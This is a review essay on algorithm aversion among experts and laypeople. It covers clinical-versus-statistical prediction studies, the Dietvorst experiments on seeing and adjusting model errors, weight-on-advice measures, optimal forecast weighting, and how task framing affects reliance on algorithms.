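# Algorithm aversion among experts, and whether being able to check the machine changes it

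## What algorithm aversion is and how it is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on an algorithm's forecast or classification less than its accuracy warrants. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistakes, became less willing to bet on it, even after seeing it outperform a human. Complaints about this tendency are much older than the name. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, and although the formulas have mostly done as well or better, most of the experts have not changed how they work.

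"Algorithm" has a broad meaning in this literature. Dietvorst and colleagues count any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed methods ranging from a single cut-off on one measurement to early artificial intelligence. All of these methods use a fixed procedure to turn inputs into a prediction, with no human judgement in between. A modern learned model with millions of fitted parameters also qualifies, but some of the best-known experiments used something much simpler. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, averaged other people's guesses and told some participants that the result came from an algorithm. Such experiments measure how people respond to the word "algorithm", and it is an open question how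 far their findings apply to a model that an engineer has worked with for a year.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Burgess's study of 3,000 released prisoners. To predict who would succeed, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each man, such as his offence, sentence and age, were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Of the men that two of the psychiatrists expected to succeed, 85% and 80% did, compared with 76% for Burgess's tally. Of the men they expected to fail, 30% and 51% did, compared with 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists could also set doubtful cases aside, while the tally had to produce a prediction for every man.

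In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing "clinical" prediction, in which an expert combines the facts in his head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines them. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduce his count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they are selected. The formula did roughly as well as the experts or better in all but one. Grove and Meehl later wrote that this exception rested on inflated statistics and should have been a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalizing from these results, since nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

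In one study in the collection, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was borderline significant. Weak counsellors who used the formula's table did as well as the good ones.

The most often cited count is now *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl report that the formula won in 64 studies, the clinician won in 8, and the two nearly tied in the other 64, almost half the total. A win meant a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. But in most of the studies the clinician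 had all the formula's information and more, which should have helped. The review covered only health and behaviour, so it doesn't show how a learned model compares with an engineer judging a turbine blade.

Most professionals went on using their own judgement anyway. In 1986, Meehl offered several explanations, including ignorance of statistics, fear of unemployment, a threatened self-image and the feeling that an equation treats a patient as an object. These explanations are shrewd, but they rest on his own observations of his colleagues. Dietvorst and colleagues later noted that most writing on the causes was still based on anecdote.

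### Three behaviours under one name

Several of the 2015 experiments put participants in the position of an admissions officer with a statistical model. Such an officer may show algorithm aversion in three ways. She may choose to have her own forecasts count instead of the model's, even though the model's are better. She may adjust her estimate less towards a figure from a model than towards the same figure from a colleague. Or she may use the model willingly until it gets an applicant badly wrong, then stop using it, though she would have forgiven a colleague the same mistake.

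Researchers have called all of these algorithm aversion, but a person can show one without the others. Someone who picks her own forecast over a model's may have no view about machines and simply be confident in her own judgment. Someone who ignores a model's advice may ignore everyone's. To isolate a response to machines, an experimenter needs to compare the algorithm with a human who is equally or less accurate, or have both make the same error. Algorithm aversion is therefore defined more narrowly here than in everyday use, as relying on an algorithm less than on an equally or less accurate human, or abandoning it faster after the same error.

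Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same number and changed only its stated source. They found that laypeople gave the number more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm, and named this algorithm appreciation. This does not contradict the 2015 result, because their participants had not yet seen the algorithm err. They also point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 experiments as evidence of a general distrust that those experiments did not show.

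Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which a person accepts a machine's output even though available information shows that it is wrong. An example is a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. One person can make both errors, discounting the machine when it is right and following it when it is wrong, and her average reliance would still look sensible. The goal therefore has to be appropriate reliance rather than more trust for its own sake. Appropriate reliance means that a person follows the machine when doing so should improve the decision, and otherwise does not.

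### Weight on advice

Choices are easy to count but crude. For numerical judgements researchers mostly use weight on advice, which needs a first estimate, then the advice, then a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 60, sees the machine's estimate of 80 and settles on 66, she has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. People occasionally move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues, following common practice, reset such values to 0 or 1. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it is very sensitive to small revisions when the two are close. If the first estimate is 79 and the advice is 80, a one-point revision towards the advice changes the weight from 0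 to 1.

People discount advice in general, so a weight of 0.30 on a machine's advice is not by itself evidence of algorithm aversion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that people move on average 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggests low quality, 37% when it is neutral and 48% when it suggests high quality. Measuring aversion to machines therefore requires comparing the weight people give machine advice with the weight they give human advice.

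Weight on advice and choice also measure different things. Logg and colleagues argue that people can endorse an advisor and still go with their gut, whereas weight on advice records whether their judgement moved. But it requires a first estimate made before the advice arrives, and many professionals never make one at work. Laboratory advice also tends to be very good. In one task, Logg and colleagues told participants that a man in a photograph weighed 163 pounds when he weighed 164, so moving further toward the advice made nearly everyone more accurate. Outside the laboratory, where advice may be worse, giving it a high weight can be a mistake.

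### How much weight is right

To call a weight too low, one needs to know the right one. The standard answer comes from the economics of combining forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace it to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 worked out the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. Suppose that neither the expert nor the machine is biased, so that each one's errors average out to zero, and that their errors are independent. Then:

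best weight on the machine = expert's error variance ÷ (expert's error variance + machine's error variance)

The standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical miss, and the variance is its square. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 for the expert and 6 for the machine, the best weight on the machine is 100 ÷ (100 + 36), or about 0.74. The table gives the error for various weights, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.5.

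| Weight on the machine | Error, independent | Error, correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.50 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.74 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 (machine alone) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If their errors are independent, an expert who gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0.30 improves on her own error of 10 but is still less accurate than the machine alone. The combined estimate beats the machine only if that weight is above about 0.47. The best combination does beat it, even though she is the less accurate of the two, because her errors partly cancel the machine's.

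The same rule gives the benchmarks that advice researchers use. Advice from a stranger who is as good as you should get a weight of 0.5, and the average of 314 such strangers should get 314/315, or nearly 1. Logg and colleagues gave some participants one person's guess and others an algorithm's output based on 314 people's guesses. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but the algorithm's weight was 0.66 below its benchmark and the person's only 0.26 below. Whether they favoured or neglected the algorithm therefore depends on whether its weight is compared with the person's or with the benchmark. A good deal of the disagreement in this field likewise depends on the choice of comparison.

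An expert may give the machine a low weight because she distrusts it or because she overrates herself. In the example, an expert whose typical error is 10 will give the machine about 0.31 if she judges it correctly but believes her own error is 4. She will give it the same weight if she knows her own error but believes the machine's is 15. She distrusts the machine only in the second case. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people respond too little to AI predictions more because they overrate their own information than because they underrate the AI. If that holds for experts in other settings, proof of the machine's accuracy would correct the smaller of the two mistakes.

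The benchmark's assumptions often fail, most commonly because the expert and the machine usually work from much the same data and so share errors. In the right-hand column, the weight that was best for independent errors gives 6.2, slightly worse than the machine alone. The best weight there is 0.92, and the gain from using it is negligible. At a correlation of 0.6, the expert's estimate adds nothing.

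*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people overlook the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. For example, a doctor may not realise that the AI's recommendation already takes a key test result into account, and so count the test twice. An extra informative signal cannot, on average, worsen the decisions of someone who combines evidence perfectly, but it can worsen those of someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent. With enough overlap in the model, either the human alone or the machine alone does better than the human assisted by the machine. This complicates the usual view of aversion as a mistake, because an expert who discounts a machine that uses the same evidence may be avoiding a real error.

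Private information, relevant facts that the expert has and the machine lacks, causes the opposite problem. The 0.74 is an average over cases. If the expert knows that the machine's data came from a faulty sensor today, and that the machine's typical error on such a case is 30, the right weight for that case drops to 0.10. Such facts can matter a great deal. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions did not.

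Another difficulty is that hardly anyone knows the two variances. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* compares weighting by ability with simply averaging or picking one estimate. Weighting by ability is most accurate if the judge sees the difference in ability without error. If she misjudges it, the best strategy depends on the size of the difference and of her error. Wang and colleagues report something similar among professional forecasters, where equal weights are notoriously hard to beat. In the independent case above, a simple average gives an error of 5.8, still lower than the machine's alone, so averaging is a reasonable choice for an expert who doesn't know whether she or the machine is more accurate.

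### What "checking the machine" can mean

Experts often say they would rely on a machine if they could check it. They may mean any of four things by this, and each provides a different part of what the benchmark requires.

A track record is the machine's scored performance over many past cases, and it is direct evidence of the machine's error variance. Showing that the machine is better takes more cases than one might think. If the expert's typical error is 10, the machine's is 6, and both errors have bell-shaped distributions, the machine still misses by more than the expert in about one case in three. Someone who watches 15 forecasts should expect the machine to do worse than the expert on about five of them.

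People can gain the same knowledge from their own cases by learning each outcome afterwards, but often they learn only some of the outcomes. A parole board that keeps a man in prison never finds out whether he would have reoffended, so it can learn which releases were mistakes but not which refusals were unnecessary. This selective feedback can leave even an experienced board confident in mistaken judgments.

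Testing one output before acting on it differs from checking a machine's average accuracy because it concerns only the case at hand. A scale can immediately check a guess at a man's weight, but no test available on admission day can settle a forecast of how a student will turn out. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a person can tell whether a particular output is right. When it is high, the weighting formula hardly matters, because the person can test the output and use it if it passes. If the test takes as much effort as doing the job by hand, the machine saves little work.

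Inspecting how the model works mainly helps with checking the assumptions. Anyone could read Burgess's list of 21 factors to see whether it included a prisoner's new job offer, and so whether the board had information that the tally left out. They couldn't learn from the list how often the tally was right, and a large learned model has no such list.

In the 2015 experiments, the participants who saw the model perform were given a short track record. In the first experiment, it showed the model's prediction and the true result for each of 15 applicants. These participants received no feedback once the paid forecasts began, and they could not test a prediction before their pay depended on it.

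## Choice experiments on seeing an algorithm err and being allowed to adjust it

The 2015 experiments consisted of five studies with 2,367 participants. In four of them, Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not. These studies are the best-known evidence that errors reduce people's trust in an algorithm more than their trust in a person.

### A bet on the model or on a person

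Three of the studies used the records of real MBA students. Participants played an admissions officer and predicted each student's percentile on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect, the employer's prestige and early career success. They had eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and the statistical model used the same eight. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports.

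In the first MBA study, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another group watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. They made one choice for all ten, so they could not follow the model on some applicants and overrule it on others. The airline studies had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast. In the last MBA study, people chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part in the first study.

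The model was more accurate in every study. In the MBA task, people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's, and in the airline task it was 90% to 97% larger. Of the 741 people who saw both records, 610 (83%) saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

Dietvorst and colleagues charted the share of people who chose the model and gave a significance test for each comparison. The last column below is an estimate from those tests of the difference between people who saw both records and people who had not seen the model perform.

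| Study | Task | Alternative to the model | Human's extra error | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA students | Oneself | 15% | About 40 points |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Oneself | 97% | About 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | Oneself | 90% | About 15 points |
| 4 | MBA students | A stranger | 15% | About 24 points |

The drop was much smaller in the airline task, where the model's error was about half the humans' error. The participants and stakes also differed, so the model's larger advantage may not explain the smaller drop. But the pattern doesn't support the idea that people ignore how much better a machine is.

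Study 3a had the weakest result of the four. Its overall drop was only just significant (p = 0.03), and the drop among people who had seen the model win was not significant (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues had also already seen weaker results in similar studies, so they repeated the study with 1,036 people. The drop held up in that larger sample, including among those who had seen the model win.

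The participants were laboratory volunteers with an average age in the low twenties and online workers in their thirties, all playing the role of admissions officers. An experienced officer would have years of her own cases to draw on when placing the bet, and these experiments can't show how she would weigh 15 forecasts against that experience.

### Do people forgive humans more easily?

Dietvorst and colleagues attributed the result to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants' confidence ratings, on a five-point scale, support this. In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2, while those who had seen it rated theirs at 2.5 to 2.6. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence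 in it in all four studies, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one.

That exception matters because it came in the study where the human was a stranger. Watching the stranger's forecasts lowered confidence in the stranger from 3.11 to 2.79, and watching the model's lowered confidence in the model from 3.30 to 2.86, a similar fall. In the other studies people were judging themselves, and they may well have forgiven their own mistakes more readily than those of another person or a machine. Bets still moved away from the model when the alternative was a stranger, so self-regard can't explain everything. But they moved less, and people were more willing overall to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

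The participants' numerical estimates also make the asymmetry look weaker. In the first study, the control group thought the model would land within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model said 28%. The true figure, inferred from the bonuses, was about 18%, so losing confidence in the model made their estimate more accurate. People's estimates of their own performance also became more accurate. The control group expected to land within five percentiles 37% of the time, and those who had seen only their own results said 27%, when the true figure was about 14%.

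In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right and themselves to get 17. People who had seen both records expected 16 and 9. The model actually got 6 right and the humans 2. Both estimates were roughly halved, and the model's dropped by more because it started higher. People who had seen both records still rated the model as the better forecaster, which makes it harder to attribute their preference for their own forecasts to a mistaken belief about accuracy. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

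People's overconfidence in themselves also contributed. One study gave everyone both records and varied the payment rule. Fewer people chose the model when a forecast earned money for landing within 20 percentiles of the correct answer instead of within 5. The easier target raised people's confidence in themselves without changing their confidence in the model.

Forgiving a person's errors sooner than a model's can be reasonable. Participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and if so, a person's past errors are a poorer guide to their future ones. Participants were wrong about this task, where average human error in the first study was 26.7 percentiles during practice and 26.6 in the paid round. The same belief could be right in a job where people do improve with feedback.

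### Gambling on a near-perfect answer

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) offers an explanation for algorithm aversion that doesn't assume a special dislike of machines. In nine studies with 4,820 people, Dietvorst and Bharti found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before, which they call diminishing sensitivity to error. For example, people mind being off by 2 instead of exactly right much more than being off by 12 instead of 10. Someone with this sensitivity will accept a forecaster who is worse on average in return for a better chance of an almost perfect answer.

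Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, describes the feeling with a simple formula:

felt penalty = error^α, with α between 0 and 1

Suppose α is ½, so the felt penalty is the square root of the error. A forecaster chooses between a machine and herself, first in a predictable task and then in an unpredictable one.

| Forecaster | Errors | Average error | Average felt penalty |
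|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, predictable task | Exact in 6 cases of 10, off by 4 in the rest | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Machine, unpredictable task | Off by 4 every time | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Herself, as she imagines it | Exact in half the cases, off by 9 in the rest | 4.5 | 1.5 |

In the predictable task, the machine has the smaller average error and is more often exactly right, so she uses it. In the unpredictable task, the machine still has the smaller average error but is never exactly right. She expects to be exactly right half the time, so she relies on herself. Part of her mistake is not seeing that she would also be exactly right less often in a harder task. But even if her expectation were accurate, she would be choosing the larger average error.

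According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants in one experiment would pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, the researchers made outcomes harder to predict while the algorithm kept using the best possible strategy. As the uncertainty grew, people turned to their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

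Dietvorst later asked online workers to imagine predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and to rate how happy they would be with each possible result on a nine-point scale. Happiness fell by 2.3 points between an exact prediction and one that was off by one petal, and by no more than 0.95 points for each additional petal of error. About a quarter of the participants reported only one drop in happiness, nearly always at the first petal of error, as if the size of an error did not matter.

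Whether such a preference is a mistake depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. If a miss by nine does nine times the damage of a miss by one, the forecaster in the table would do better to use the model. If only exact forecasts are useful, she is right to rely on her own, provided she really is exact half the time. The 2015 MBA task was of this second kind, since it paid only for forecasts that were close to the truth. But the model made more of those too, and using it would have earned participants $1.78 on average in the first study, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

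The gamble on perfection is only partly convincing as an explanation of the 2015 results. In the airline studies, participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to be perfect. Even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, and 55% of those who had, so something besides the hope of a perfect answer put off those who didn't choose it. Still, seeing the records had cut the model's expected lead from about 14 exact ranks to about 7, so people hoping for a perfect answer would have had less reason to choose the model than before.

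Dietvorst has since suggested a further explanation, which Chicago Booth reports. He argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets some target, when they ought to ask whether it is better than the human. In one study, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stayed with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. This fits the 2015 findings, since seeing the model's errors shows people that it misses the target but does not count against the human, who was not being held to that target. An engineer who rejects a model for missing a tolerance that the current method misses more often is reasoning in the same way.

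### Whether trust comes back

The 2015 participants made one all-or-nothing decision shortly after seeing the errors, whereas people at work use the same machine day after day. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, objected that most studies measure algorithm use only once and so miss how it changes.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had participants manage flood protection on a river over ten rounds. In each round, participants forecast the next turning point of the water level, saw advice, revised their forecast and then learned the true level. They lost money for every centimetre of error. Half believed the advice came from an algorithm and half believed it came from a human expert, but both groups saw the same numbers. The advice in the first round was badly wrong, and following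 it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the advice in later rounds was good.

The algorithm and the human expert made exactly the same mistake. After this bad advice, the weight people gave to advice changed by about the same amount for both between the first and second rounds. Between the second and tenth rounds, it rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 0.32 more after allowing for people's initial expectations. By the end, people relied more on the algorithm than on the expert.

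However, only 87 people were left in the analysis, and the estimates are imprecise. The first comparison is compatible with the algorithm losing as much as 0.3 more weight than the expert, which would be a very large effect given an average weight of 0.36. The later recovery was significant only at the 10% level until the researchers adjusted for expectations. The study gives reason to doubt that a visible error always causes a lasting drop in reliance on an algorithm, but it is too small to rule out such a drop.

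The two experiments also differed in the errors that participants saw. Leffrang and colleagues showed participants one terrible forecast followed by nine good ones, along with the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods, so the bad forecast could look like a rare exception. In the MBA task, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average, so disappointing forecasts were normal and more were certain to come. Leffrang and colleagues also let participants follow the advice partially, which the 2015 design did not allow.

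Renewed reliance is not always good. Leffrang and colleagues warn of "blind use" of algorithms and cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which nearly 80% of participants wrongly agreed with a flawed computer system for criminal law.

### Letting people change the forecast

If people reject a model because they must accept its forecasts entirely or not at all, letting them adjust the forecasts might make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this with a new task, predicting high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. This time, participants read before choosing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, instead of watching it err.

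In the first experiment, one group had to choose between the model's 20 forecasts, unchanged, and their own. Another group could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. A fourth group did not have to choose, but saw every forecast and could use it as they liked. A later experiment cut the permitted change to 5 and then to 2 percentiles. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also included an experiment with the airline task in an earlier draft of the paper.

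| Task and participants | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any change to 10 of the 20) |
| Airline ranks, 1,040 online | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks), 77% (any change to 10 of the 20) |
| Test scores, 816 online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

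The bottom row is the most surprising, because cutting the permitted change by 80% made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. People also didn't make the full changes they were allowed. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

In both test-score experiments, people who could adjust the model were more accurate than people who could not, because more of them used it. Their changes did little to improve the model's accuracy. In the airline experiment, 77% of people chose the model when they could freely change ten of its forecasts, yet this group was no more accurate than the group that couldn't change it at all. Some of those who used the model altered its forecasts so heavily that they lost the benefit.

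In the first round of a final experiment with 818 people, the researchers assigned each person to use the model unchanged, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust it freely. People then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. Even after learning this, more than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form. In the second round, those who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, much the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. People had picked their own methods, which could distort these figures, but the groups offered limited adjustment also did better as a whole than the groups offered free adjustment.

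People who could adjust the model in the first round were also more willing to use it unchanged in the second (30% compared with 12%). Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that having some control had raised these participants' opinion of the model. They also note that people assigned to the unchanged model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how badly they would have done. Seeing their own errors might have had the same effect as having control.

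The earlier draft also concluded that control makes people more forgiving, because the satisfaction and confidence of those who could adjust the model fell less after they learned their results. The final version leaves this out. Participants gave their second ratings after reading about two alternative methods, and comparing the methods might have caused the change in ratings.

In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a statistical model's forecasts and others another person's, describing both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles had nearly the same effect in both groups, raising the share who chose the person's forecasts from 21% to 41% and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%. People seem to dislike binding themselves to forecasts that aren't their own,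 whether a person or a model makes them.

In the same figures, 54% of people turned down the unchangeable model, while 79% turned down an unchangeable person with the same stated accuracy, so more than twice as many accepted the model. On the definition used here, that is the opposite of algorithm aversion, though a manager who saw only the 54% would have called these people algorithm-averse. The result agrees with other evidence that laypeople often favour an algorithm before they have seen its errors.

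### Why control is not checking

The adjustment experiments do not show that people accept an algorithm once they can catch its mistakes. A person who may move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles can reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles by at most 2, and only by guessing the right direction every time. If she may move each forecast by up to 10, she can reduce the error by up to 10. If people wanted the option in order to correct errors, they should have found the larger allowance far more attractive, and they did not.

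Adjusting a forecast also doesn't help a person judge whether it is good. An admissions officer who lowers an applicant from the 70th percentile to the 68th knows no more than before about how the applicant will do, because she has not seen the model's record, learned an outcome, tested the forecast or discovered which facts the model leaves out. She has gained a part in the decision, which she may value, and people in the two-round experiment were more satisfied when they had one.

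Control becomes useful when a forecaster has some other way to check the forecast. If she knows that an applicant's test score belongs to someone else, permission to change the forecast lets her act on that knowledge, and a limit of 2 percentiles would be absurd. Dietvorst and colleagues accept this point. Their draft cites a study of supply-chain companies in which Fildes and others found that experts' large adjustments to algorithmic forecasts reduced error, while their small ones were unnecessary and didn't help. A tight limit would have allowed only the small adjustments. Such a limit suits a setting like the test-score task, where the person has no information beyond what the model uses, but it could do harm where experts have information the model lacks.

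### Showing people how the model works

Participants in these experiments knew the model's inputs and its average error, but not how it made its predictions. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the adjustment design in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, but showed some participants how the model worked. Their 280 online participants used six facts about the weather and the time to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The hourly average was 190 bicycles, and the model's average error was 80.

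The model was a generalised additive model, which starts from a baseline and adds a separate amount for each input. A person can therefore see how temperature affects the prediction on one curve and how the time of day affects it on another. Half the experimental conditions included these curves. Some participants had to use the model unchanged or not at all, some could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, and some could use it freely.

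People again chose the model more often when they could adjust it (74%) than when they couldn't (51%). Seeing the curves made little difference to this choice, with 64% of people who saw them and 60% of those who didn't choosing the model. Average errors were lower with the curves in all three adjustment conditions, but not significantly.

| | Average error with curves | Average error without curves |
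|---|---|---|
| Take it or leave it | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Adjust by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Use freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Bohlen and colleagues conclude that control does more than transparency to overcome aversion, but their data support this only weakly. About 180 people made the choice, so the 4-point difference is compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 18, and the top of that range is not far below the 23-point effect of adjustment. The researchers calculated that they would need 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw. Participants also saw the curves before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not measure whether participants studied them.

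Bohlen and colleagues also found that 68 participants beat the model, 67 of whom had access to its predictions. They take this as a sign that people can spot and correct the model's shortcomings. Some participants probably did, but anyone who makes only small changes to a model's predictions will sometimes beat it over 20 cases by luck. People working without the predictions hardly ever will, because their typical error is much larger.

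The experiment was also a poor test of inspection because the participants had the same six facts as the model. They knew nothing extra, such as that a street festival was on that afternoon, so they couldn't use the curves to check whether the model had allowed for it.

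## How the task changes reliance in advice experiments and meta-analyses

People often prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's before they have seen any errors. Logg and colleagues found this preference in several quite different tasks, and other researchers have looked for the kinds of task that reverse it.

### The same number under two labels

In the experiments below, the advice was the same number under both labels, and was in fact an average of earlier participants' answers.

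| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 215 | Average of 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How a stranger would rate a possible date | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The man's weight again | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

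In the most unexpected result, participants in the dating task gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as human. They read a description of "Julia" or "Mike", saw a photograph of someone else, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. Logg and colleagues also gave the materials to 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgement, and offered a prize for accurate predictions of the results. On average, the researchers expected the advice labelled as human to get 0.14 more weight.

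Part of this effect may come from people undervaluing averages rather than liking algorithms. The average of many guesses is usually much more accurate than a single guess, yet participants gave the average of earlier participants' guesses a weight of 0.30 and a single participant's guess 0.35. Separate groups gave these weights, so the comparison is loose. But if people don't realise how good an average is, the word "algorithm" could bring their opinion of it closer to what it deserves. The human advisors were always ordinary participants, so these experiments can't show whether people would favour an algorithm over a specialist.

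Another 52 people in the last experiment could choose whose advice to see, and 39 chose the algorithm, so the preference held when people compared the two advisors directly. It was weaker when people could choose their own estimate instead. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 experiments and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

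Both groups had almost the same confidence in the model (3.80 and 3.72), but one group's confidence in themselves (2.86) was higher than the other group's confidence in a fellow participant (2.53). The 22-point difference therefore reflects how people see themselves more than how they see machines. The 2015 experiments showed a similar difference.

These results are also consistent with the aversion that follows visible errors. People who haven't seen an algorithm's record have to rely on their expectations, and participants in the larger 2015 airline study expected far too much. People with such high expectations will give the model a lot of weight at first and be disappointed later, so the same inflated expectation may lead to appreciation before they see how the model performs and aversion afterward. This would not explain everything in the 2015 results, but it does mean that initial enthusiasm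 is a poor guide to how people will treat a model once they have used it.

Logg and colleagues point out that financial, geopolitical and environmental forecasts are often made years before anyone can score them. In these fields, first impressions of an algorithm can last a long time, and people may decide how far to trust it without ever seeing it be right or wrong.

### Tasks that seem to need a human

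In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments on when consumers trust algorithms. They found that people trust algorithms more for tasks that seem objective, which involve measurable facts, than for tasks that seem subjective, which depend on opinion or intuition. According to the journal version, four of the experiments were online laboratory studies with just over 1,400 people, and the other two were field studies with over 56,000.

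One field study ran advertisements offering advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the ad for the human and 0.5% on the ad for the algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, and the difference was not significant. One strength of the study is that people did not know they were in an experiment about algorithms. But a click shows only that someone was curious enough to look, and the ads gave people no reason to think that one source was more accurate.

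The dating ads seem to contradict Logg and colleagues' dating experiment, perhaps because the alternatives to the algorithm were different. Participants in the experiment compared it with 48 strangers guessing from a photograph, whereas people who saw the ads could imagine a professional matchmaker. The people who saw the ads were also looking for help with their own love lives rather than guessing a number about Julia's. People may accept an algorithm's estimate of a stranger's taste but still want a person's advice about their own.

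In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues kept the task the same but changed its description. Participants predicted the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. Some participants also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. For them, the description made little difference, and reliance was 0.40 and 0.36 respectively.

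Changing a few sentences nearly halved people's reliance, although the index and the algorithm stayed the same. Participants seem to have considered whether the task suited a machine. Castelo and colleagues report that people were less willing to believe that an algorithm beats human judgement at a subjective task, even when shown that it does.

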